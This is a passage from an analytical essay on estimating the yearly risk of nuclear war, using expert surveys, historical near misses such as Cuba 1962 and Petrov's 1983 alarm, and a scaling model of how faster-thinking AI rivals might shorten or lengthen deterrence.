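Other estimates come from surveys of nuclear specialists and skilled forecasters. The largest is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network published in 2024. They asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5 per cent. The superforecasters' was 1 per cent, according to PR Newswire's press release, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Members of the public gave about twice the specialists' figure.

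Spread evenly over 21 years, these answers equal about 0.24 per cent a year for the specialists, 0.05 per cent for the superforecasters and 0.5 per cent for the public. The specialists' figure is about a ninth of Lundgren's, but the questions differ. An exchange that stopped after one or two weapons would count as nuclear war for Lundgren but would probably not kill 10 million people. The survey also covers the years after 2024, while his figure describes the Cold War. But the survey includes every nuclear-armed state, so the risk for any one pair of rivals must be lower than the total.

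If no such war has happened by 2045, it will still be unclear which group was right, because the specialists gave that outcome a 95 per cent chance and the superforecasters gave it 99 per cent.

More recent work has looked at the later steps of Hellman's chain, for which he had no past events to count. For *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) held three workshops in which subject experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of escalation in specific hypothetical cases. The workshops were partly meant to measure how much the participants disagreed and to find out why. This approach could narrow ranges like Hellman's 10 to 50 per cent, but it cannot give a yearly risk without a separate estimate of how often such cases arise.

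### Whether the numbers mean anything

In 2008 Hellman proposed that leading scientific bodies estimate the failure rate of deterrence. According to an account from Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, his proposal led to a study ordered by Congress. The National Academies published the results as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), but the study committee gave no estimate. It concluded that there is little direct evidence and that analysts often have only expert opinion, which is subject to the experts' own biases. Because the uncertainties are so large, the committee found it unclear how relevant an overall figure would be to policy.

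The National Academies' second-phase volume, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), states that a reliable analysis of total risk must in principle describe every way the present could lead to the outcome. No estimate of the risk of nuclear war comes close to doing this. Scouras, who sat on the committee, has separately written that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

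These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure. They apply less to the upper bound of about 4 per cent, which requires neither expert opinion nor a complete list of scenarios, though it does assume a constant hazard. The National Academies committee also suggested that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones. An analyst may be able to show that one arrangement is twice as dangerous as another without knowing how dangerous either is. Similarly, it may be possible to estimate how much faster thinking multiplies each part of a standoff's risk without knowing the absolute risk.

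Confident predictions have failed before, which is another reason for caution. In a 1950 essay, the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected one of three outcomes by the end of the century, barring something quite unforeseeable: the end of human life, a collapse into barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly of major weapons. None of them happened. In a 1960 speech, C. P. Snow warned that some bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued and more countries joined it. That prediction had failed by 1970, although it was more conditional than later summaries suggest.

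If Russell was 95 per cent sure that one of his two disasters would happen within fifty years, he was assuming a risk of about 6 per cent a year. His failed prediction, like Snow's, is therefore evidence against a yearly risk of several per cent. It is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 per cent a year, which would have given fifty years of peace a 61 per cent chance.

The estimates are also not fully independent. Hellman's chain, his elimination argument and Lundgren's crisis route all draw on the Cuban missile crisis, and the specialists in the survey no doubt had it in mind too. If historians have misjudged how close that crisis came to war, most of the estimates are wrong in the same direction. A figure of 1 per cent a year is reasonable for worked examples, but 0.1 per cent is also consistent with the evidence and would make the median duration ten times longer.

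| Estimate | What it measures | Approximate yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bare record, 1949–2026 | Nuclear war between nuclear-armed rivals | 0 to 3.9% |
| Hellman, chain of steps | First nuclear use in a crisis like Cuba | 0.2% to 1% |
| Hellman, chain of steps | Full-scale war from a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, elimination | Full-scale nuclear war by any route | 1% (0.3% to 3%) |
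| Lundgren | Nuclear war by three routes during the Cold War | 2.1% (0.4% to 6.7%) |
| Baum and colleagues | Nuclear attack by one state on another, fourteen scenarios | No total given |
| Nuclear specialists, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | 0.05% |

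## What the nuclear near misses show

How much a near miss should raise an estimate of the risk depends on what prevented war and how much else would have had to go wrong for war to begin. Historians have reconstructed four cases well enough to attempt such an estimate, although the witnesses contradict one another on several details.

### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and almost all his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. The White House prepared a speech announcing that the air strikes had taken place. Neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion, which came out only in 1992. Kennedy pressed newspapers to hold the story back for a week. Hellman thinks this gave him and some advisers time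 to recognise the danger and choose a naval blockade instead.

The worst day was 27 October. Captain Chuck Maultsby, flying an American U-2 spy plane over the Arctic, lost his way and strayed deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102s took off from Alaska to escort him home. Because of the crisis, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of conventional ones, and the only remaining control over them was each pilot's discipline. Maultsby got out before the Soviet fighters reached him or the F-102s. The two sides avoided a clash because their fighters never met, not because a safeguard worked. If they had met, a pilot would have had moments to decide whether to fire. A nuclear shot would have led to full-scale war only if the Soviets had replied and the fighting had escalated further.

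About an hour after Maultsby got lost, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any missile site that did this, but Kennedy now decided not to, which infuriated the military. An attack would have killed Soviet soldiers and put the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, under the same pressure to retaliate.

That night the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above its conning tower with searchlights and fired their cannon, while destroyers cut across its path. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute, pieced together what followed from Soviet submariners' recollections. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought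 war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back, and the order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

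Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept unit on B-59, gave a different account, in which the danger came before the submarine surfaced. According to his account in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only public account he described a nuclear launch only as something that might have happened, and did not mention his own part. He said that within a couple of minutes it became clear that the aircraft were firing past the submarine.

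In Ketov's version, the order would have led to war only if it reached the torpedo officer, the crew fired, the Americans answered with nuclear weapons, and the exchange spread beyond the sea. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy pledged in return not to invade.

### The training tape of 1979

On 9 November 1979 the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, reported a massive Soviet missile launch. Hellman quotes an account by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. According to Gates, William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 220 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and told Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off. Odom then rang again to report 2,200 missiles.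 One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone President Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD took eight minutes to reach its conclusion about the alarm. These numbers don't match those in Gates's story. Odom also listened in on a warning call in June 1980, so Gates may have merged two alarms. Sources also differ on the cause. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, and the simulated attack spread widely through the nuclear command network. Staff at the warning centre were sceptical from the start because relations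 with Moscow were fairly calm, and the radar sites reported seeing no attack.

If Gates's version is right, only three steps remained: Brzezinski had to call Carter, Carter had to order retaliation, and the forces had to carry it out. Brzezinski thought everyone would be dead in half an hour, so eight minutes left some time to spare, but a missile from a nearby submarine would have left none. A month earlier, a warning system had falsely reported such a launch off the coast of Oregon, and in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom recalls wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

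### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite signalled a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had his crew check the equipment and software, which seemed to be working. But the satellite's visual images showed no launch, and he reported the alarm as false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more than a few missiles, and that the system, in service for less than a year, was not yet reliable. A later inquiry reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

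In the usual account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, disputes this by following the alarm up the chain of command. It appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, as other alarms did with some regularity, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there considered acting on it. If they had, the next steps would have been these:

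1. The duty officer at the General Staff validates the alarm and sets up a conference call between the top political and military leaders.
2. The leaders agree to send a preliminary command. In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes it possible to transmit one.
3. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
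4. The leaders decide whether to order a launch.

A false alarm produces no explosions, so leaders following this procedure would have stopped at the third step. The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its forces to survive. One Soviet document assumes that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet planners had considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because their radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough. The satellites provided a second source of information but did not give them any more time.

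Other Soviet errors fit this pattern. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the site to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had activated the procedure for retaliation.

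However, Podvig is describing how the system was meant to work, and the surviving evidence comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Soviet leaders could technically have launched on warning. Podvig also notes that the threshold for the preliminary command was not very high, since it did not order a launch, but it did authorise at least one reserve command post to launch if that post detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership. From the early 1980s the Soviet Union was preparing to launch during an attack, though only after the first explosions. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch. If Russian practice has changed to match, a repeat of the 1983 alarm would be more dangerous.

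### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists in northern Norway launched a research rocket towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian early-warning radar. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. By all indications the radar raised an alarm.

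The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for sending the preliminary command, to talk to his military chiefs. Podvig doubts that he did. No disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if the conference took place, no account describes the leaders sending the preliminary command, and the wait for explosions would still have followed that command.

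A rocket that rises to 1,500 kilometres comes down after about 22 minutes, so the operators had at most that long before the alarm ended on its own. It is unclear whether anyone needed to intervene. Norway later improved its notification procedures.

### How a near miss becomes a probability

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war and tails means no war. A run of tails gives little information about the chance of heads. But if the coin sometimes teeters on its edge before falling, heads must be more likely than the results alone suggest. He thinks this clearly happened in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

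Precursor analysis turns this comparison into a calculation. An analyst lists the near misses in a period of T years and estimates, for each one, the probability p that it would have continued to war. The yearly hazard rate is then roughly

$$h \approx \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{T}$$

Suppose there were three near misses in 66 years, with a 10 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. The average risk of war would be about 0.17 per cent a year, and nine-tenths of it would come from the worst event. A long list of minor incidents therefore adds less to the risk than one might expect.

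Estimating p is difficult because nobody has seen the last steps. Concorde engineers had records of the first two steps, burst tyres and punctured fuel tanks. They could have estimated the other two, a fire and then a crash, from other aircraft, with corrections for differences in airflow and ignition sources. For nuclear war, Hellman suggests using cases in which non-nuclear deterrence failed, such as the outbreak of the First World War, and war games that got out of hand. In one American game in 1983, senior officials used real war plans, and limited American nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange. These are weaker substitutes than other aircraft because players in a game know that nobody will die, while fuel burns in much the same way on any plane.

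Hellman's estimate for B-59 depends heavily on judgement. He considers 25 per cent reasonable for the chance that the crew would have used the torpedo, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. Ketov's version offers no obvious basis for a number, because in it a blocked stairway stopped the order before anyone could argue about it. The 25 per cent is also the chance of a single nuclear explosion at sea, not of a full-scale war.

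Podvig's argument does little to weaken Hellman's case, which rests mainly on Cuba. Hellman's own lists of dangerous events include neither the 1983 alarm nor the Norwegian rocket. The central launch procedure also did not protect the torpedo on B-59, because Soviet practice gave crews control of naval weapons once the weapons were on board. The argument matters more for Lundgren, who counted 1983 as the one actual mistake in his analysis and assumed that both sides were under pressure to launch on warning from about 1976. If Podvig is right about Soviet practice, Lundgren's estimate for mishaps is probably too high.

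The number of remaining steps can also make a near miss seem safer than it was. Suppose a false alarm has to get past five checks, each of which fails one time in ten. If the checks fail independently, one alarm in 100,000 gets through. But suppose that leaders already expect war during one alarm in a hundred, and that each check then fails half the time. About one alarm in 3,100 now gets through, and almost all of the risk comes from those rare cases.

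This is an example of common-mode failure, in which a single shared cause defeats several safeguards. In 1979 the simulated attack appeared on screens across the command network, so agreement between the screens did not confirm that an attack was under way. The radars were a useful check because the tape did not feed them. Crises can also remove safeguards, as happened when the F-102s took off with nuclear missiles. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites another case, from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which the political scientist Scott Sagan documented. In the rush to put missiles on alert there, a single crew became physically able to launch them, though it did not have the authority.

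### A safeguard or a piece of luck

Petrov's decision can count as evidence of safety or of danger. On one view, a safeguard worked as intended, because the Soviet system gave the duty officer a second source of information and a chance to question the computer, and he used both. But another officer might have trusted the computer, in which case the outcome depended on who was on duty that night.

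A fair test is how often the event would have ended well if it had happened many times, with different people and in different circumstances. Podvig thinks someone higher up would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false whatever Petrov reported. The B-59 incident does much worse on this test, because the blocked stairway was an accident and only one of the four submarines sent to Cuba had the brigade's chief of staff on board. The 1979 alarm falls somewhere in between, because checking with the radar sites was good practice, but the calm that made people doubt the alarm was luck.

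Some safety came from operators' distrust of their equipment. In the mid-1970s a technical fault automatically ordered about thirty Soviet missile command centres to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig thinks that the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems made operators more willing to dismiss false signals. A more accurate system would raise fewer false alarms, but people would be more inclined to believe each one.

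Surviving one error does not ensure that the next will be less likely. After three more incidents in May and June 1980, the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

### A record written by survivors

By definition, every near miss in the record ended without nuclear war. Baum and colleagues pointed out, in discussing years of peace, that a war which wiped out humanity would leave nobody to count it, and the same point applies to near misses.

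Suppose dangerous incidents occur at random, with an average of ten in a given period, and each has a 30 per cent chance of ending in such a war. Only about 5 per cent of possible histories would reach the end of the period. The survivors would find seven incidents on average, only three too few, because they could not see any that had ended in war. But if they judged the danger by how the seven had ended, they would put the chance of war at zero instead of 30 per cent. The number of near misses is therefore a better guide than the fact that they all ended well. If each incident had only a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, the survivors would find 9.9 on average, which is almost exactly right.

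Most nuclear wars would leave historians alive to record them, so secrecy may distort the record of near misses more than survivorship bias does. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years, and there is almost no documentary evidence of Soviet nuclear accidents. Podvig is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are now known. Retelling can also make an event seem worse than it was, and Yeltsin's story of the nuclear suitcase may be an example.

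### What stopped each one

| What helped | Where it helped | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Slow physical steps | The blocked stairway on B-59, the distance between Maultsby and the fighters, the Soviet wait for explosions | Minutes, or as long as the missiles took to arrive |
| A person who hesitated | Arkhipov on B-59, Petrov in 1983, Kennedy after the loss of the U-2 over Cuba | Minutes for Arkhipov and Petrov, longer for Kennedy |
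| Independent sensors | The American radars in 1979, the visual picture in 1983 | Minutes |
| Talks between leaders | The agreement to remove the missiles from Cuba | Days |

The talks over Cuba needed days, and so did Kennedy's change of mind. On the first day he favoured an invasion, which might have started a nuclear war, but he later chose a blockade. Because a blockade works slowly, both leaders had a chance to negotiate before their forces fought. In the Middle East crisis of October 1973, the United States raised its nuclear alert after the Soviet Union threatened to intervene. The crisis ended the next day, after the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, pressed Israel to spare an Egyptian army it had surrounded. Neither crisis could have been resolved this way within the half-hour flight of a missile.

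Hesitation and independent sensors helped only because the decision could wait for minutes. Arkhipov needed time to recognise a signal, and NORAD needed eight minutes to reach its conclusion. The Soviet approach of waiting for explosions required forces that could survive a first strike and leaders willing to rely on them, but it didn't require anyone to judge the alarm correctly before a deadline.

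Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of superpower war to "successful, and sometimes barely successful" management of a continuously high risk, which relied partly on having hours rather than seconds to decide. They are writing about wars between the superpowers' allies and clients, and the Cuban crisis supports their point. The false alarms show that minutes were sometimes enough. None of the four cases shows talks, a second sensor or a hesitant officer preventing a war within seconds.

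## How faster thinking changes the risk per human year

A simple way to estimate the risk for fast-thinking rivals is to apply the human yearly risk to each year they experience. If a standoff run by people has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, then by this reasoning rivals who think a thousand times faster would have a more than 99.99 per cent chance of going to war within one calendar year. The economist Bryan Caplan argued along these lines on Econlib (2016) when he assessed *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a future society of "ems", human minds copied into computers. Because ems would experience years in a single day, he argued, a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation would become a very high risk in each human generation.

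Multiplying the risk per human year by a thousand is right only if crises become a thousand times as frequent and the rivals handle each one no better than people would, and either assumption could be wrong.

### The scaling formula

Leave aside, for the moment, accidents that happen in calm periods. The hazard rate is then the number of crises per human year, c, times the chance that a crisis ends in war, w. Let c₀ and w₀ be the values for rivals who think at human speed, and let each change as a power of the speed factor s:

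$$c(s) = c_0\,s^{a}, \qquad w(s) = w_0\,s^{-b}$$

Multiplying them gives

$$h(s) = h_0\,s^{a-b}$$

where h₀ = c₀w₀ is the hazard at human speed. The exponent a describes how fast crises multiply. If a = 1, doubling the speed doubles the number of crises per human year. If a = 0.5, doubling it adds about 41 per cent, and if a = 0 it adds nothing. The exponent b describes how fast extra deliberation lowers the risk of each crisis, so at b = 1 doubling the speed halves that risk. Nobody has measured either exponent, and the true relationship may not be a power law at all. The formula is useful mainly for comparing assumptions.

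Hanson puts the typical speed of an em at 1,000 times human speed in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. The table uses that speed (s = 1,000) and h₀ = 1 per cent a year as illustrative values.

| a | b | Hazard per human year | Median duration | Chance of failure within one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | about 25 days | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | about 2 years | 27% |
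| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 69 years | 1% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0003 | about 2,200 years | 0.03% |

Multiplying the human risk by speed gives only the first row of the table. A hazard of 10 per human year is a risk of nearly 3 per cent a day. At that rate, the rivals would still have 69 years of thinking time before the chance of war reached 50 per cent, the same as people would have at a risk of 1 per cent a year.

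In the earlier example, a crisis occurs every 20 years and has a 20 per cent chance of ending in war. With a = 1, the fast rivals have 50 crises a year, about one a week. With b = 0.5, the chance of war in each crisis drops from 20 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, but the median standoff still lasts only about two years. With b = 1, the chance drops to 0.02 per cent, which is just enough to offset the extra crises. In the last row, crises stay as rare as before and the rivals think harder about each one, so speed makes the peace last longer.

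The longest duration in the table is about 32,000 times the shortest, although h₀ and s are the same throughout. For very fast rivals, the exponents therefore matter much more than the tenfold difference between yearly nuclear risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

### What each cause keeps pace with

A single value of a hides the fact that different causes of war would speed up by different amounts.

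| The cause keeps pace with | Examples | How much more often at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Worn-out hardware, earthquakes, solar storms, a change of government among the humans | No change |
| Number of decisions | A mistaken order, a software fault that only a rare situation triggers | Up to 1,000 times, and more if extra copies also make decisions |
| Number of crises | Misreadings and miscalculations under tension | As many times as crises multiply |
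| Number of technical advances | A new way to find hidden forces or disable them | Depends on how much laboratories and factories speed up |

Causes of failure that depend on calendar time are the easiest to predict. A cooling pump, for example, wears out after a certain number of hours of use, no matter how much thinking the computers beside it do. As the rivals think faster, these causes make up a smaller share of the total risk.

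Faster thinking could raise the yearly risk of a disastrous mistake if it leads a rival to make more decisions. Suppose one in a million important decisions is a disastrous mistake. A rival that makes 1,000 such decisions a year then has a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year. A rival that makes a million would make one disastrous mistake a year on average, and its chance of making at least one is 63 per cent. But a fast rival could still make only 1,000 decisions and use the extra time to check them, so the number of decisions is a better guide to this risk than speed of thought.

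Technical advances lie somewhere in between, because research needs experiments and equipment as well as thought. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect advanced AI to speed up innovation dramatically, including innovations that spread the means of global destruction. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander guesses at how soon after AGI an AI that controls laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in one year. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this happens within two years, 50 per cent within ten and 75 per cent within fifty. If a discovery that threatens one side's second-strike capability comes along about once in 30 years at the human pace, a hundredfold speed-up would bring one about every four months. The defence might be new shelters or spare power stations, which would take longer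 than that to build.

In the sum of these hazards, the fastest-growing one soon dominates at high speeds:

$$h(s) = \sum_i h_i\,s^{a_i-b_i}$$

If 0.9 percentage points of the 1 per cent annual hazard come from causes tied to calendar time, and 0.1 from causes that scale in proportion to thinking speed, the total hazard at s = 10 is 1.9 per cent a year, less than double the human figure. At s = 1,000 it is about 101 per cent a year, and the median duration is roughly eight months. Estimating a from moderately fast systems would give about 0.28 and badly underestimate the danger from very fast ones.

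Within a single path to war the opposite is true, because the slowest step limits the speed of the whole path. For example, a crisis might take 20 years to develop, including two years of construction and transport that faster thinking cannot speed up. At s = 1,000 the other 18 years shrink to about a week, but the crisis still takes about two years to develop. Crises become about ten times as frequent, and they could not exceed ten times however fast the systems think.

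Most quarrels between AI rivals might depend on slow physical events, but these two results suggest that the standoff could still be short if there is even one path to war on which every step is fast. The obvious candidate is a path that runs entirely through software.

### The case that crises keep pace with thought

The rivals' most important dealings would be with each other. Each would test the other's networks, move copies of itself, bargain over computing power and respond to the other's latest moves. Distance would hardly slow this down. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, so a round trip takes about a fifth of a second. At s = 1,000, that is like waiting a little over three minutes for a reply. If most quarrels begin in these exchanges, a is close to 1.

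Bostrom and Shulman write that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often in digital time as they have historically in human time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. At s = 1,000, an 80-year life would span 80,000 years of the rivals' history. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an "ultra-stable peace". Their conclusion is conditional, however, and they give no argument that upheavals would in fact keep to digital time.

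Caplan expects the risk of conflict to rise over time, because within a few of their own generations ems would develop a separate identity and social network. At s = 1,000, a thirty-year em generation lasts 11 days. Something similar could happen between two AI systems that keep learning or rewriting themselves. By March, they might be very different from the systems that reached an understanding in January. This drift requires no construction or transport. But while they drift, the rivals also have time to learn how to live with each other, so the passage of that time could affect b as well as a.

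### The case that they do not

Many of the things rivals fight over are physical, such as land, ore, power stations and chip factories, and they change hands or come into use only as fast as machines and materials allow. At s = 1,000, a two-week sea voyage would take 38 years of thinking time, and a power station that takes three years to build would take 3,000 years. A rival that wanted to threaten the other with new forces would first have to wait for them to be built or moved. If crises come from events like these, a is near 0, and the rivals spend most of their thinking time with nothing new to fight over.

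History provides a rough test, because communication became much faster in the nineteenth century. Letters once took over four months to get from Japan to Britain and back, so British ministers in Japan had to rely on their own judgement (Nicholls, 2009, *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century*). If an exchange by telegraph took two days, diplomatic communication became about sixty times faster.

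*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new war started every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars fit a constant rate. If the frequency of wars had risen in proportion to a sixtyfold speed-up, about thirty a year would have started by the end of the period. Even with a = 0.5, the frequency would have risen nearly eightfold. World population also grew from about one billion to over six billion, so governments, armies and firms must have made far more decisions in total, without a matching rise in wars.

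The record is less informative about smaller changes. Large wars, which Clauset defines as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began on average every 6.2 years up to 1939 and every 12.8 years afterwards. Clauset calculates that the calmer pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be told apart from luck. A doubling or halving of the rate could therefore easily go unnoticed in the record of large wars.

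The economists Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf came to the opposite conclusion by also counting smaller clashes. According to the University of Warwick's *Wars steadily increase for over a century*, the number of pairs of states in conflict rose from 6 a year between 1870 and 1913 to 31 a year in the Cold War and 36 a year in the 1990s. But the number of states also rose, from 47 to 187, which multiplied the number of possible pairs by 16. The rate per pair, which is what matters for a standoff between two rivals, therefore fell by more than half. Clauset warns against reading much into such figures, because most pairs of countries have little reason to fight and no easy way to do so. Including those pairs makes war look rarer even when the number of wars has not changed.

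Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, object that most of these clashes were nothing like wars. The data include a three-day dispute in 1997 in which Canada seized four American fishing boats, whose captains paid fines and went home. Only about a fifth of the 1,553 disputes in which a state used force led to any recorded deaths. Gleditsch and Pickering found that wars and serious international crises had both become less frequent in recent decades. Serious crises are the closest match to c in the scaling formula, so their frequency is better evidence than the count of all disputes. AI rivals might likewise have thousands of minor clashes a day without more crises.

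In their reply, *The frequency of wars*, Harrison and Wolf (2014) maintain that the rise in conflicts is real and attribute it to the formation of states and their capacity to fight. The first cause cannot operate if the number of rivals stays at two, but the second could, because Harrison and Wolf think economic growth made destructive power cheaper relative to civilian goods. If they are right, faster technical progress could bring more conflict even if faster communication does not.

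The telegraph let people send messages faster but not think faster, so none of this evidence can show what happens when the decision-makers themselves speed up. It still counts strongly against the idea that crises automatically keep pace with communication, and it makes values of *a* near 1 harder to assume without argument. We can infer little from it about a conflict conducted entirely through software, which was not possible before the late twentieth century.

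### How much extra deliberation helps

Whether speed leaves more time to think depends on what sets the length of a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. At s = 1,000, two rivals could do thirteen days of consecutive thinking in about 19 minutes. If events sped up by the same factor, each rival would have as much time to think as Kennedy had, and speed alone would give b = 0. If ships and construction work stretched the crisis to thirteen calendar days, each rival would have more than 35 years of thinking time.

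A high a is therefore hard to combine with a high b. Fifty crises a year at thirteen days each come to 650 days, so on average almost two would be going on at any moment, and the rivals would have to divide their attention. Suppose they devote a fixed share of their thinking to crises. If crises multiply by s^a, the thinking available for each one multiplies by only s^(1−a). If the risk of war in a crisis falls with the square root of the thinking that goes into it, then

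$$b = \frac{1-a}{2}$$

With a = 1 this gives b = 0 (the first row of the table), and with a = 0 it gives b = 0.5 (the last row). With a = 0.5 the median duration at s = 1,000 is about 12 years. Speed shortens the standoff whenever a is greater than a third. The square root is only an assumption, but some link of this kind must hold unless the rivals give crises a growing share of their attention or find help elsewhere. For example, extra copies could examine different possibilities in parallel, or the rivals could have better judgement than human leaders.

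Speed can also make decisions worse. In *Under the Wire*, a history of how the telegraph changed diplomacy, Nickles finds that the faster pace of disputes encouraged statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war in crises that developed quickly. Software may not be swayed by emotion or public opinion, but the telegraph also sped up events while people thought no faster than before. AI rivals would be in a similar position if their weapons and messages became a thousand times faster while the systems that decide on war thought only ten times faster than people. Each crisis would then get a hundredth of the thought that a human crisis gets, and b could be negative.

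A negative b can shorten deterrence only so far, because the chance that a crisis leads to war cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the example with fifty crises a year, the median duration falls from 25 days to 5 if every crisis leads to war. There is no similar limit on how much a positive b can lengthen deterrence.

### Whether subjective speed is the right measure

The risk per human year seems to depend more on how often a system makes consequential decisions than on s, its subjective speed of thought. A system that thought a hundred times as fast as a person but acted only once a year would start few crises. Subjective speed could still matter if faster thinking usually produces faster decisions. Beyond some point more thought rarely changes the answer, and a fast system reaches that point sooner, so it can act sooner. This argument is plausible for routine choices but less convincing for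 a decision to attack, where a mistake could be so harmful that another subjective year of thought, which takes under nine hours at s = 1,000, could easily be worthwhile.

Better models may also think more slowly. Developers can often improve a model's answers by making it larger or letting it reason for longer, and both make it slower to answer. For the hardest decisions, owners may prefer the best answer to the quickest one, so s for those decisions might settle at 10 or 100, or even below 1. Competition could push s up again, because a side that takes an hour to decide may lose forces to a rival that takes a minute. A side can safely use its slowest and most careful model only if its forces can survive the delay.

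Current systems write much faster than people speak. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists measured speeds for 87 models in June 2026, in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one after another. GPT-5 Codex produced 195 tokens a second, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 222, and Mercury 2, the fastest, produced 1,075. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, and people speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. By this measure, the three models write about 60, 70 and 320 times as fast as a person talks. With a = 1 and b = 0, a speed factor of 60 gives a median duration of about 14 months, and 320 gives about 11 weeks.

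Speaking speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, however, because people do much of their thinking without words and a model may need thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that a person sees at a glance. Models also differ in how many tokens they need. Artificial Analysis (2026), which measures AI models, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in its index of coding agents. A model that produces 80 tokens a second and needs 12,000 for a task finishes in two and a half minutes, while one that produces 200 a second but needs 60,000 takes five. The time a system takes to reach a decision of a given quality would be a better basis for s than its output speed.

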